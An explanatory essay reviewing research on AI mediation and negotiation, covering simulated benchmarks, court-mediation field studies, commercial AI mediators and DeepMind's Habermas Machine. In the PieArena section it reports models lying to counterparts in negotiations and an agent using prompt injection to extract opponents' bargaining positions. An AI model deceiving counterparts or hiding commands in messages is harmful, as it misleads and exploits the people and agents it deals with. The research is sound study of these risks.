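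Liu and colleagues compared talks that had no mediator, a generic mediator or a "socially intelligent" mediator. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 played the parties, who ranked the options on each issue but did not assign them point values. Both mediators ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The generic one had simple instructions about when to speak and what to say. The socially intelligent one looked for clashing perceptions, negative emotions, faulty reasoning and failed communication, then drafted several responses and used the one it rated highest.

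To measure agreement, GPT-4.1 noted each speaker's attitude to every issue that came up, then rated each pair of parties from 0 to 1 on five questions:

- Do they share an overall goal?
- Do they understand the problem in the same way?
- Do they accept the same terms?
- Is there a cooperative tone, "openness to compromise" or mutual respect?
- Do they make decisions in a similar way?

The agreement score is the average of the five ratings. Consensus change is the average score over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten. Only one of the five questions is about the terms, and it covers whether the parties accept them, so a poor deal can get the top score. On the question about tone, willingness to make concessions counts as agreement in itself.

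| How the parties behave | No mediator | Generic mediator | Socially intelligent mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.74% | 20.13% | 22.59% |
| Avoiding | 17.49% | 14.31% | 13.25% |
| No set style | 11.36% | 10.93% | 11.39% |
| Competing (the hard setting) | 6.83% | 7.01% | 10.65% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the hard setting, where consensus rose by 10.65 per cent with the socially intelligent mediator, 7.01 per cent with the generic one and 6.83 per cent with no mediator. The socially intelligent mediator therefore added 3.8 percentage points, while the generic one added almost nothing. When the parties avoided conflict, both mediators did worse than no mediator. Each figure is an average of 30 conversations, reported without a margin of error.

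Tone makes up a fifth of the score, so an improvement of 0.19 in the tone rating would account for the whole 3.8-point rise. A mediator could produce that by making the parties more polite, without changing the terms.

The score may even penalize the questions that lead to trades. GPT-4.1 also rated how well each mediator message addressed the problems in the conversation, and these ratings had no correlation with the change in consensus over the next five turns (0.01). Liu and colleagues suggest that skilled mediation often brings hidden disagreements into the open before it resolves them. Asking two parties which issue matters more to each of them does this, and the difference in their answers makes logrolling possible. A developer who tuned a mediator to raise consensus within five turns might train it to avoid such questions.

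The instructions also make it hard to tell where any compromise comes from. They describe every simulated party as "willing to make compromises and find a middle ground with others", even in the hard setting. Liu and colleagues tried scoring the parties' preferences among the listed options, but stopped partly because the parties kept introducing new or intermediate ones. An intermediate option may just split the difference, while a new one may bridge the parties' interests. Counting each kind would have been useful, but the consensus score doesn't distinguish between them.

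### Real disputes with hidden priorities

*SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test in which the mediator has to work out the parties' priorities from what they say. An AI research tool searched the web for well-documented disputes in eight fields. GPT-5.4 then turned each dispute into a fictional scenario with two parties, up to four topics and a few concrete options per topic. It also divided 100 points unevenly among the topics for each party. Yun and colleagues ran every scenario three times without a mediator and kept it only if all three runs ended in an impasse. They continued until they had 40 scenarios, five in each field.

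One scenario is based on the long fight over closing Mount Sinai Beth Israel, a hospital in Manhattan. In the fictional version, the owner wants to close a hospital that is losing money, and a state regulator wants to protect patients and staff. They have to agree on emergency care in the neighbourhood, investment in the hospitals that will take the patients, protection for workers, and accountability for services that the owner cut too early. The options for accountability include a public apology with a $5 million grant programme and a compliance plan with no apology.

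The mediator receives the background, the topics and the conversation, but not the weights, which the mediators in the jersey experiment could read on the screen. The parties have instructions to pursue high-weight topics, "flex on low-weight ones" and not state their priorities directly. Where two parties' weights differ, an attentive mediator could therefore infer the difference from what each party pursues and concedes.

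DeepSeek-V3.2, an open Chinese model, plays the parties and also scores the transcripts. It rates agreement on each topic from 1 to 5 at every turn that bears on it. Yun and colleagues convert the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, average them across topics, and compare runs with and without a mediator:

consensus gain = (consensus with mediator − consensus without) / (1 − consensus without) × 100

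Suppose the four topics in the hospital dispute end with ratings of 2, 2, 3 and 1 without a mediator. These convert to 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 0, for an average consensus of 0.25. With a mediator, the ratings are 4, 3, 3 and 2, for a consensus of 0.5. The mediator has closed a third of the 0.75 gap to full consensus, which is a gain of 33.3. The parties still have not fully agreed on any topic, and the dispute may have ended in an impasse.

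Yun and colleagues tested eight models as mediators on 15 versions of each scenario. One was the original, and the others changed the parties' negotiating style, temper or cultural background, added a third party, or lengthened the history of the dispute. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini had the highest average gain, 34.4, and the smaller of two Qwen models had the lowest, 15.7. The average gain across all eight models ranged from 41.3 in commercial transactions to 16.6 in disputes within an organisation. Most older negotiation datasets consist of transactions, so tests based on them probably overstate how well AI mediators perform.

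The 34.4 figure includes versions of the scenarios that Yun and colleagues deliberately made harder. On the original scenarios, the larger Qwen model closed 55.8 per cent of the gap. The two proprietary models tested, GPT-5.4-mini and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, were also small versions. Yun and colleagues used the full GPT-5.4 to write the scenarios but did not test it as a mediator. Within the Qwen family, the larger model's average gain was almost twice the smaller one's (30.7 compared with 15.7), although size didn't predict the ranking across families. A third of the gap is the best result among these eight models, and stronger models may do considerably better.

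Intervening more often did not help. The smaller Qwen model and Solar-Pro-3 intervened at nearly a third of their opportunities, compared with 23 per cent for the two best mediators, and had the two lowest gains. Liu and colleagues found something similar when they compared three models on one of their cases. Claude Sonnet 4 responded fastest to a fall in consensus but achieved about half the consensus change of OpenAI's o4-mini, which was the slowest.

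Some of the differences between conditions may come from the formula. Gains fell by 14 to 67 points when the parties were accommodating, which Yun and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of one-sided conflicts. But accommodating parties may reach a high consensus without a mediator, and the formula then magnifies small differences. A drop in consensus from 0.9 without a mediator to 0.85 with one gives a gain of −50, while the same drop from 0.5 to 0.45 gives −10.

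### Agreement is not value

The two bakers with opposite priorities would get the highest possible consensus score for splitting the oven time and the storeroom equally. They would get the same score for trading one for the other, which is worth 30 points more to each baker, so a mediator could close the entire consensus gap in every dispute without finding any trades.

The researchers did check their scores against human judgement. When people compared two snippets of a negotiation from ProMediate, their choice of the one showing more agreement matched the score in 91 per cent of cases. In SoCRATES, the model's ratings at the end of a dispute correlated at 0.80 with those of two graduate students trained for the task by a researcher. These are good results, but the human raters were also judging agreement, and ProMediate's guidelines for them listed movement towards "a shared understanding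 or compromise" as a sign of agreement.

A third simulation comes close to directly comparing integration with compromise. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentMediation, a system built from 330 civil disputes in a database released by the Supreme People's Court of China. The parties state their claims, and the mediator receives the established facts and drafts a solution with its legal basis. They then discuss the draft for up to five rounds before the mediator gives a final version. The researchers ran more than 14,000 of these simulations.

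The researchers measured four outcomes. The success rate is the share of disputes in which every party accepts the final solution. The simulated parties rate their own satisfaction from 0 to 100, and a language model acting as an outside judge uses the same scale to rate consensus and the risk that the dispute will go to court. In one set of runs, the researchers gave all the parties in a dispute the same strategy.

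| Strategy of all parties | Success rate | Satisfaction | Consensus | Litigation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborating | 99% | 61.1 | 76.3 | 19.0 |
| Compromising | 99% | 58.7 | 75.3 | 19.3 |
| Accommodating | 97% | 53.4 | 75.5 | 16.8 |
| Avoiding | 37% | 44.7 | 60.8 | 25.5 |
| Competing | 11% | 35.0 | 33.0 | 64.0 |

Chen and colleagues define collaborating parties as seeking win-win outcomes, and compromising parties as seeking a middle ground through mutual concession. This is nearly Follett's distinction, yet consensus differs by only one point between the two, and none of the three ratings differs significantly. Perhaps the models that tried to collaborate compromised anyway, or perhaps they found better agreements and the ratings didn't reflect it. To find out, we would need to know what the agreements were worth to the parties.

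The accommodating parties reached about as much consensus as the other two cooperative groups and had the lowest litigation risk, but they were less satisfied. Chen and colleagues call this surface-level consensus, in which people agree outwardly after giving up what they wanted. The satisfaction ratings are the weakest part of the evidence, since the model's ratings matched those of legal experts only modestly (a kappa of 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The experts agreed with each other about as little, at 0.34.

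SoCRATES is the closest of the three to measuring value, because its parties already have weights for the topics. Calculating joint points from its transcripts would take four more pieces of information:

- **The final terms.** The evaluator already records each party's position on a topic by the letter of the option, so this is mostly a matter of reading the log.
- **The value of each option.** A weight of 30 on accountability doesn't tell us how many of those 30 points the regulator gets from a public apology and how many from an independent reviewer. Each party needs a level between 0 and 1 for every option.
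- **The value of no agreement.** Each party's profile describes in words what it will do if the talks fail, and this needs a number too.
- **The value of terms that aren't on the list.** Someone has to ask each simulated party what a new option is worth, in the same units as the others.

For new runs, the model that writes the scenarios could supply most of these numbers in advance, and the parties could then pursue them. For the existing transcripts, someone would have to estimate them from the short statements of what each party wants, preferably without knowing how the dispute ended. A computer could then easily find the best package. In the hospital dispute, which has three topics with four options each and one with three, it would have to check only 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 192 packages.

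Option values would also show whether the disputes are worth settling. When a dispute ends in an impasse three times out of three, the parties may have missed a good deal, or there may be no deal that is better for both than walking away. Yun and colleagues designed their scenarios to be resolvable, but they can't verify this without option values. If a scenario has no good deal, a mediator that raises consensus would be persuading at least one party to accept a deal that is worse for it than walking away.

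### Models bargaining for points

In experiments where models negotiate for themselves, researchers usually give every term a value. Negotiating differs from mediating, but logrolling requires the same reasoning in both, so these experiments can show whether models are capable of it.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* tested this in a competition where 278 participants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held about 180,000 negotiations with each other. In one exercise in the final round, the agents negotiated only the price of a chair. The other two, a tenancy and a job contract, covered several issues and left room for trades. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance.

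Warm agents achieved higher joint value mainly because they closed more deals. When they reached a deal in the exercises with several issues, they earned fewer points for themselves than colder agents did, while dominant agents earned more. Dominant agents also claimed more in the haggle over the chair, but their deals were not significantly more valuable to the two sides together. A friendly mediator may therefore produce more settlements without improving their terms.

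Preparation looks more promising. The agent that earned the most points in the exercises with several issues had instructions to reason step by step before it spoke. It had to rank its goals, value each item, set its limits, consider what the other side probably wanted, and compare strategies. It was in the 99th percentile for value created, and its counterparts gave it the second-highest satisfaction ratings in the competition. Since this was one agent among hundreds, we can't be sure that the preparation caused these results.

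Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *PieArena*, because they compared models with people and tested the effect of preparation separately. They used exercises from an MBA negotiation course at an elite American business school. One exercise was a job offer with several issues, for which they measured the "total pie", the joint surplus that the two sides gain over what each would have without a deal. It averaged 0.874 on a normalised scale across 23 pairs of students. They also had 13 models negotiate the same job offer, each against a copy of itself, with and without what they call shared-intentionality scaffolding. This adds steps in which the model records its estimate of the other side's perspective and preferences, then chooses a goal and tactics for the next round.

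| Model | Total pie, model alone | Total pie, with scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 |
| Grok-3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |
| *Student pairs* | *0.874* | |

Pairs of GPT-5 created about 10 per cent more surplus than pairs of students. Without scaffolding, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 also did significantly better than the students, while Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4.1 and several others did significantly worse. With scaffolding, no model did significantly worse than the students. The strongest models' results hardly changed, presumably because they already take the other side's preferences into account without a prompt.

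These results show that language models can find trades among listed issues, and that the best models do it better than business students who have nearly finished a negotiation course. Weaker models improve a great deal when they have to write down what the other side wants. A mediator could use the same method for both parties, although it would have to infer two sets of priorities instead of one.

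GPT-4.1, which powered both mediators in ProMediate's main comparison, was one of the models that created significantly less value than the students. When Zhu and colleagues checked the models' calculations in negotiations against other models, GPT-4.1's were right 5.4 per cent of the time and GPT-5's 99.6 per cent. A mediator that can't work out what a package is worth will have trouble telling a good trade from a bad one. Weak results from GPT-4.1 are therefore a poor guide to how well later models could mediate.

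GPT-5 also negotiated against students directly, but these experiments report how the parties divided the surplus, not how much they created, so they can't show whether a person and a model find good trades together. In a negotiation over the price of a property, where the total was fixed, GPT-5 took 60.3 per cent of the surplus. In a hiring negotiation over seven issues, students who had just been coached on this kind of negotiation took 53.8 per cent, which was not significantly more than the share taken by GPT-5 with the scaffolding. This comparison shows that GPT-5 can compete with trained people.

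The job-offer exercise is a limited test of integration. A model that bargains with a copy of itself may find its counterpart unusually easy to predict. The exercises are adapted from standard business-school cases, so the models' training data may have included similar ones. Because the list included every issue and its points, the results concern logrolling, not bridging.

They do suggest a simple test of mediation, which is to put a mediator between two of the weaker negotiators. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash create a surplus of 0.754 by themselves. If a mediator that could see neither side's points raised this to 0.95, it would have discovered the two sides' priorities and turned them into trades, and the score would show how many points each side gained. The test would also need a safeguard that Zhu and colleagues used, admitting a model to their main experiments only if it reliably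 walked away from an exercise in which no deal could benefit both sides.

AI negotiators can also give a mediator bad information. In exercises between models, Zhu and colleagues judged that Gemini 3 Pro lied at a rate of about 40 per cent, GPT-5.2 at 34 per cent and Grok-4 at 11 per cent. A model that lied more than its opponent tended to get a larger share. In the MIT competition, one of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection (hiding commands in its messages) to make opponents reveal their bargaining positions. A mediator that has heard both sides in confidence would be an even better target, because it knows what each side is willing to give up.

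### What simulated parties cannot show

A simulated party has no interests beyond its instructions. Suppose a mediator asks a model playing a hospital's owner why it refuses to apologise. The model will make up a reason that suits the role, such as a fear of lawsuits. The mediator might then suggest a statement of regret that can't be used as evidence in court, and the owner might accept. This would show that the mediator can invent a sensible option from a stated interest, but not that it would find out what worries a real hospital executive, who may not know or may not want to say.

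Even a model that represents a real person can be a poor substitute for that person. Two agents can agree on a trade that is excellent by their own rankings but disappoints their owners. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees who wanted to give away a book talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and an agent then traded for each of them with other people's agents. Each employee also ranked ten books, which makes 45 possible pairs. The agent picked the book its owner preferred in 61 per cent of pairs, or about 27, while guessing would get 22 or 23 right. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. But it also found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because they had too little information about the people they represented.

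Anger is artificial too. In SoCRATES, a party is calm or volatile depending on whether its prompt contains a 0 or a 1. Human judges shown two conversations could usually pick the one in which the party had the more reactive setting (87 per cent of the time for DeepSeek-V3.2), and every mediator did worse when both parties were reactive. The setting therefore changes how the parties talk and how the dispute goes, but what calms a model may not calm a person. In the jersey experiment, one seller gave up a nearly finished deal over an apology. We can only use a simulation to estimate how often people do this if its model reproduces human pride accurately, and models differ enormously in how readily they walk away from the same dispute.

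When Yun and colleagues used the larger Qwen model instead of DeepSeek-V3.2 to simulate the parties, the size of the consensus gains changed, but the three mediators they retested kept much the same strengths and weaknesses. The benchmark is therefore more useful for comparing mediators than for estimating how much of a real disagreement any of them would resolve. Its findings about culture call for the same caution, because the Korean, Chinese and American parties are the same model given different summaries of national survey scores, and they all use English.

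Whether parties would accept a solution may be the hardest thing to simulate. In AgentMediation, simulated parties to the same set of disputes accepted the solution 99 per cent of the time when instructed to compromise and 11 per cent when instructed to compete. Real people decide for themselves how far to give way and, unlike models, then have to pay the money or make the apology. Chen and colleagues had legal experts compare 20 simulated mediations with versions that other experts had reconstructed from the case files. The evaluators usually had no preference, and the simulations evidently look realistic to lawyers. But the records of the real sessions are confidential, so the comparison can't show whether the actual parties would have accepted the same terms.

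People may also refuse trades that a scoring system counts as gains. Zhu and colleagues point out that their scoring does not account for taboo trades, such as giving up safety for money. In the hospital dispute, a simulated regulator that gives 25 points to emergency care and 35 to investment will agree to close the emergency department in return for enough money for nearby hospitals. A real regulator who has promised local residents that the department will stay open may find the same offer insulting.

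## What mediators achieve in real cases

Records of real mediation sessions are usually confidential, so Chen and colleagues had to compare their simulations with experts' reconstructions. A few researchers have instead asked people who took part in sessions with human mediators what they agreed to. Their answers provide a baseline for AI. If experienced mediators settle most cases for a sum of money, a model that does the same may be no worse than they are.

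### What mediated settlements contain

The most detailed figures come from nine courts in Ohio. *Court-Connected Mediation in General Civil Cases* (Wissler, 2002) analysed questionnaires from mediators, parties and lawyers after about 1,700 mediations between 1992 and 2000. None were family disputes or small claims. On average, 45 per cent of the cases settled fully in mediation, and 82 per cent of the settlements involved only money. In the three courts that recorded exact amounts, the median was almost $12,000.

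The other 18 per cent had at least one non-monetary term. These were typically repairs, the return of property, a letter of apology, a payment schedule, a promise not to bring further claims, or an agreement to keep the settlement confidential.

Some of these terms can create value. Suppose a homeowner sues a builder over a leaking roof. Another firm would charge $7,000 to fix it, but the builder could do it for $3,000. If the homeowner trusts the builder to do the job properly, a repair is worth as much to the homeowner as a $7,000 payment and saves the builder $4,000. But confidentiality clauses and promises not to sue again are often routine, so 18 per cent probably overstates the share of settlements that are integrative.

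Only 16 per cent of settlements in personal injury cases had non-monetary terms, compared with 64 per cent in contract cases. Wissler attributes the low overall figure to the many car accident and other injury cases in the courts' caseload. An AI mediator tested only on contract disputes could therefore produce such terms more than three times as often as the Ohio mediators did overall, even if it were no better than they were at finding them.

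The law professor Dwight Golann studied disputes with better prospects, those in which the parties had a relationship. *How mediators can help with relationship repairs* (Golann, 2001) describes a survey of 32 mediators about some 60 such disputes. Of these, 44 settled, and nearly two-thirds of the settlements had integrative terms. Terms could count as integrative without repairing or continuing the relationship, and comparatively few settlements repaired it.

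| Settlements | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nine Ohio courts, all types (Wissler) | Any non-monetary term | 18% |
| Personal injury cases in those courts | Any non-monetary term | 16% |
| Contract cases in those courts | Any non-monetary term | 64% |
| Parties with a relationship (Golann) | Integrative terms | Nearly two-thirds |

Golann's figure depends on what the mediators chose to report, and they may remember their more inventive settlements best. Mediators also supplied some of the Ohio data. In *Is That All There Is?*, Riskin and Welsh (2008) report a survey of a federal court programme in California in which 87 per cent of the mediators but only 62 per cent of the lawyers thought the mediation had helped the parties identify their underlying interests. If Golann's mediators overstated their results in the same proportion, the true share of integrative settlements would be a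 little under half, still far above the overall figure for Ohio.

Even skilled mediators seem to repair relationships only rarely. Wissler, in *The Effectiveness of Court-Connected Dispute Resolution in Civil Cases* (2004), examined four studies of general civil mediation in which 5 to 43 per cent of litigants thought mediation had improved their relationship with the other side.

### Mediation compared with ordinary negotiation

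In North Carolina, researchers could not distinguish the outcomes of mediated settlements from the outcomes lawyers negotiated without a mediator. Fewer than 12 per cent of the plaintiffs who settled at a mediated conference there received any non-monetary relief, compared with nearly 30 per cent of those whose cases went to adjudication. This doesn't show that judges are better at finding integrative solutions, because plaintiffs who want something other than money may be more likely to hold out for a judgment, and a court order can burden the loser more than it benefits the winner.

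In Ohio, 96 per cent of the cases assigned to mediation eventually settled or were dismissed, as did 94 per cent of the comparison cases. Most cases that fail to settle in mediation evidently settle later, so a high settlement rate may mean only that a mediator speeds up a deal the lawyers would have reached anyway.

The parties' own judgements were mostly favourable. Of those who settled in Ohio, 56 per cent thought the settlement was very fair and 51 per cent were very satisfied with it. In another study that Wissler cites, half of the parties said the mediated settlement met their needs. This is a closer measure of integration than fairness or satisfaction, though the parties may still not know whether they missed a better settlement.

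### Why so many cases end in a single sum

A lawsuit is usually about money by the time it reaches a mediator. The plaintiff's lawyer has to state a claim that a court can recognise, and in an injury case the remedy is normally damages, which an insurer often pays. The injured person may never have met the defendant before the accident and has no reason to deal with them again, so neither can offer the other future business or cooperation.

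Lawyers, insurers' representatives and mediators also tend to keep the session focused on money. According to Riskin and Welsh, they concentrate on what a court would award and how much each side would pay or accept to avoid a trial. Welsh and Shestowsky, in *Lawyers' Client-Inclusive Negotiations*, recall that early proponents of court mediation expected the parties to play the main role and reach a customised resolution. But lawyers talked more than their clients in 63 per cent of the Ohio mediations, and clients talked more in only 6 per cent. In a Missouri survey, 87 per cent of lawyers said a mediator should know how to value a case. In a North Carolina survey, 63 per cent of lawyers thought the main purpose of mediation was to exchange offers and demands until the parties settled.

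This approach can miss interests that matter a great deal to the parties. Riskin and Welsh illustrate this with a malpractice case from Barry Werth's book *Damages*. Donna and Tony Sabia's son was born with severe brain damage at a Connecticut hospital in 1984. They needed money for his round-the-clock care, but also wanted recognition of how much they had suffered and how well they had coped.

The case went to mediation twice. At the first session, the Sabias left the room after the introductions and took part only in private caucuses. At the second, their lawyer let them stay if they held their questions until the end. Before then, Tony lost his temper with the hospital's lead lawyer, Bill Doyle, who he believed could not understand the family's situation. In fact, Doyle had grown up with a sibling who needed extensive care, but felt that showing empathy would interfere with representing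 the hospital.

Riskin and Welsh conclude that neither mediation gave the Sabias the recognition they wanted. The hospital might have given up almost nothing by stating its admiration for the family's care for their son without admitting fault. A mediator who treated the case as a dispute over payment would have had no reason to suggest such a statement.

Many court cases therefore have no integrative potential as the lawyers present them, because both sides dispute only the size of the payment. A mediator would have to uncover other interests, and we can't tell from the field studies how often these exist. Money-only settlements may be common because the parties had nothing else to exchange, or because nobody asked them what else they wanted. The large gap between injury and contract cases in the same courts supports the first explanation, while the Sabias' experience supports the second.

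The Ohio and North Carolina figures are also weak evidence about other kinds of mediation. Riskin and Welsh note that family mediation often covers a broader range of issues, and that mediators in environmental and public policy disputes commonly explore the parties' interests.

### AI mediation in actual use

Online dispute resolution is much older than language models. SquareTrade, which ran eBay's original dispute service, was taking on mediators in 1999. LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri V2, A 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026), whose writer was one of them, describes the adoption of such systems since then as lukewarm. In 2019, a program called Smartsettle ONE replaced a human mediator in a dispute from the British government's online claims service. Legal Futures' *Robot mediator settles first ever court case* reports that it settled the three-month-old dispute, over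 about £2,000 in unpaid fees, in less than an hour. The dispute was distributive, so it needed only an algorithm for finding an acceptable sum.

Dyspute.ai's Adri V2, which the company announced in January 2026, proposes settlement terms. According to Pulse 2.0's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri V2, A 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform*, Adri first questions each side in a chat that adapts to the dispute, then uses the answers to write an initial proposal. In each round, the parties can vote on Adri's proposal or make direct offers with its help.

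The voting resembles the single-text mediation that Klein and colleagues simulated, although people won't vote on hundreds of drafts. The intake chat is more promising because it could reveal interests such as the Sabias' before anyone reduces the dispute to a sum of money. Whether Adri's proposals are integrative will depend on whether it asks the parties why they want what they demand and uses their answers.

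Dyspute.ai has little evidence from real cases yet. Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion*, from the American Arbitration Association, reports that the company's pilot programmes were just beginning to produce such data. The company stopped selling directly to consumers this year and now sells to mediation providers. It hopes to work with courts and state agencies eventually, but doesn't expect courts to be the first to test its product.

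Mediator.ai, a smaller project launched in April 2026 by Freenet founder Ian Clarke, also aims to suggest settlements. EarlyTerms' *Mediator AI* (2026) describes it as the first product to frame AI mediation around John Nash's bargaining solution, which selects the agreement that maximizes the product of each side's gains over having no deal. In principle this rewards trades, but the calculation is only as good as the system's estimates of what each term is worth to each side and what each would have without a deal.

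The other project is Claudius ADR, an experimental service whose developer describes it in Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?* (2025). The AI gives the parties increasingly detailed analyses of their dispute to establish its credibility, then offers to propose a settlement figure. This is close to the evaluative mediation that many lawyers prefer. Because the proposal is a single figure, it gives the parties no way to trade one issue for another.

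Courts and arbitration institutions are using or developing related systems. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County, Stanford Law School and ODR.com have agreed to design a new case resolution platform, but it isn't yet clear whether AI will propose terms on it. The American Arbitration Association has an AI Arbitrator for two-party construction disputes in which the only evidence is documents. It also offers a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding simulated decision, according to BriefGlance's *AAA's AI Arbitration Platform Wins Awards, Signals Shift in Dispute Resolution*. Neither tool is a mediator, since the first decides the case and the second predicts a decision.

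It is unclear whether any of these services publishes the terms its users agree on. Without those terms, nobody can compare AI mediators in real cases with the human mediators in Ohio, even on a crude measure such as the share of settlements that include non-monetary terms.

### Clients who consult AI before they settle

AI already affects many settlement talks in which it has no official role. *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* (Robert, 2026) reports that more clients are turning to AI for legal guidance before they start working with a lawyer. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* say this makes cases harder to resolve. They complain that AI gives clients unrealistic expectations, introduces inaccurate or irrelevant case law, and leads clients to second-guess their lawyers.

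High expectations can easily prevent a settlement when money is the only issue. If both sides care only about the expected result, they can settle when

plaintiff's expected award − defendant's expected award ≤ plaintiff's trial costs + defendant's trial costs

Suppose a plaintiff expects a court to award $25,000, the defendant expects $20,000, and a trial would cost each of them $5,000. The plaintiff will accept anything above $20,000 and the defendant will pay up to $25,000, so they can settle between those amounts. If a chatbot persuades the plaintiff that the case is worth $40,000, the plaintiff will refuse anything below $35,000, which is more than the defendant will pay.

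Serious disagreements over the value of a case prevented settlements long before chatbots. In Ohio, mediators blamed them for 59 per cent of the failures to settle. The recent complaints don't show how much AI has added to the problem. They come from lawyers, who have a professional interest in clients trusting them over a chatbot and may remember their most difficult clients best. AI advice can also help both sides, as it seems to have done for Rana's executives, but they had training and used the model to think about the other side's interests. A client who only asks a chatbot how much a claim is worth is preparing for distributive bargaining.

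An AI mediator could give both parties the same forecast of what a court would award. This might bring their expectations close enough for them to settle, but it would keep the discussion on the payment. If the plaintiff also wants a repair or an apology, the mediator could add that to the offer, and the parties might then agree on a smaller payment.

### Confidentiality and the shortage of evidence

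Confidentiality makes people willing to confide in a mediator, but it also hides the results from researchers. In the Ohio programmes, mediators told the court whether a case had settled but not what the parties had discussed. Parties sometimes agree to keep the settlement itself secret, so the most unusual terms may be the hardest to obtain.

In *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI* (2026), Kim warns that parties who put case files or settlement proposals into commercial AI systems risk letting an outside company retain the data and may accidentally waive attorney-client privilege. Kim runs a dispute resolution consultancy, so she has a stake in the problem, but the problem is real for any mediator that depends on private caucuses. A company that promises not to keep what people tell its AI mediator will also find it harder to study whether the AI understood them.

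Another obstacle is that researchers tend not to highlight the terms of settlements. The Resolution Systems Institute catalogues studies of court mediation, and the three key findings it lists for Wissler's Ohio research cover fairness and satisfaction, lawyers' and parties' views of their settlements, and how quickly cases ended. None covers the settlement terms, although Wissler had asked about them.

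The Ohio questionnaires show that researchers can collect information about settlement terms without publishing anyone's secrets. An AI mediation company could do the same by reporting, for each type of case, how many settlements include terms beyond money and how often the parties accept a term that neither had asked for at the start. It could also ask each party privately whether they would have preferred the best cash offer. These figures might identify someone if there were only a few cases of a type, so the company would have to wait until it had enough settlements before publishing them.

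## Machines that write common-ground statements for groups

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, the AI mediator with the largest published experiments, writes a common-ground statement, a text that all members of a group with differing political opinions can endorse. It doesn't settle disputes between buyers and sellers or plaintiffs and defendants. Its designers named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, as they put it, proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

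The Habermas Machine runs on language models from 2022, and later projects use it as a starting point. For example, *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because users of such systems still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

### The 2022 predecessor

DeepMind researchers published an earlier version two years before the Habermas Machine. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained to write statements for small groups. People wrote their opinions on questions such as whether Britain should tax sugary drinks or renationalise the railways. The model drafted several statements from these opinions. A second model, called a reward model, used each person's opinion to predict how much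 that person would agree with each draft.

The system still had to choose one draft for the whole group using a welfare function, a formula that turns several people's predicted agreement into one score. Suppose four members of a group would rate the first draft six out of seven and the fifth would rate it one, while all five would rate the second draft four. A utilitarian function averages the ratings, so it picks the first draft, which averages five while the second averages four. A Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, uses only the lowest rating, so it picks the second. Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the functions they tried.

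People preferred the system's statements to those of an untrained model with a written prompt in over 70 per cent of comparisons, and to the best opinion written by a person in over 65 per cent. The human opinions were fairly easy to beat because their writers were expressing their own views, not trying to speak for a group. Of the rounds that began with the group divided, 40.8 per cent ended with every member supporting the statement.

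In another test, the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the model's input. Those members agreed less with the resulting statement, so the statements evidently depended on what people had written and weren't just vague enough to suit anybody.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, kept the two models but replaced the welfare function with a simulated election. A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on each question:

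1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons. The average length is 65 words.
2. The first model, trained on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. The reward model predicts how each member would rank the 16 candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats the process to produce several statements for the group to see.
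5. The members rate and rank these statements themselves, and each privately writes a critique of the winner.
6. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner. The members rank the new statements, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The members never talk to each other. The designers call the system a caucus mediator because it gets input from each person separately before it proposes anything, as a mediator does in a private caucus.

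The reward model learned from real rankings. It gives each statement a score for each person, and the difference between two scores determines the chance that the person prefers one statement to the other:

probability of preferring statement 1 = e^(score 1) / (e^(score 1) + e^(score 2))

If a member's scores are 1.0 for the first statement and 0.2 for the second, the model predicts a 69 per cent chance that the member will prefer the first. The model has 1.4 billion parameters, yet it predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer Google model that had a prompt but no special training for the task.

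The voting rule is the Schulze method, which organisations such as Debian and the Wikimedia Foundation have used for internal elections. It compares the candidates two at a time, and if one candidate beats every other, that candidate wins. Sometimes the majorities form a circle. Suppose nine people prefer X to Y by seven votes to two, Y to Z by six to three, and Z to X by five to four. The strength of a chain of victories is the smallest majority in it. X's chain to Z through Y has a strength of six, while Z's direct victory over X has a strength of only five, so X wins. Schulze (2018) explains in *The Schulze Method of Voting* that a good election method should keep the number of overruled voters small.

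DeepMind needed a voting rule that works when several candidates are nearly identical, as a language model's drafts often are. Suppose three of five members want to lower the voting age for local elections only, and the model writes three slightly different versions of that statement. If each of the three prefers a different version, a rival statement with two votes would win a simple count of first choices. The Schulze method compares statements in pairs, so each version beats the rival by three votes to two. Voting theorists call this resistance to vote-splitting independence of clones.

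When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement of its statements. But a ranking doesn't show how strongly anyone feels. In the earlier example, the draft that four members rate 6 and one rates 1 would win four votes to one against the draft that all five rate 4, however strongly the fifth member objects.

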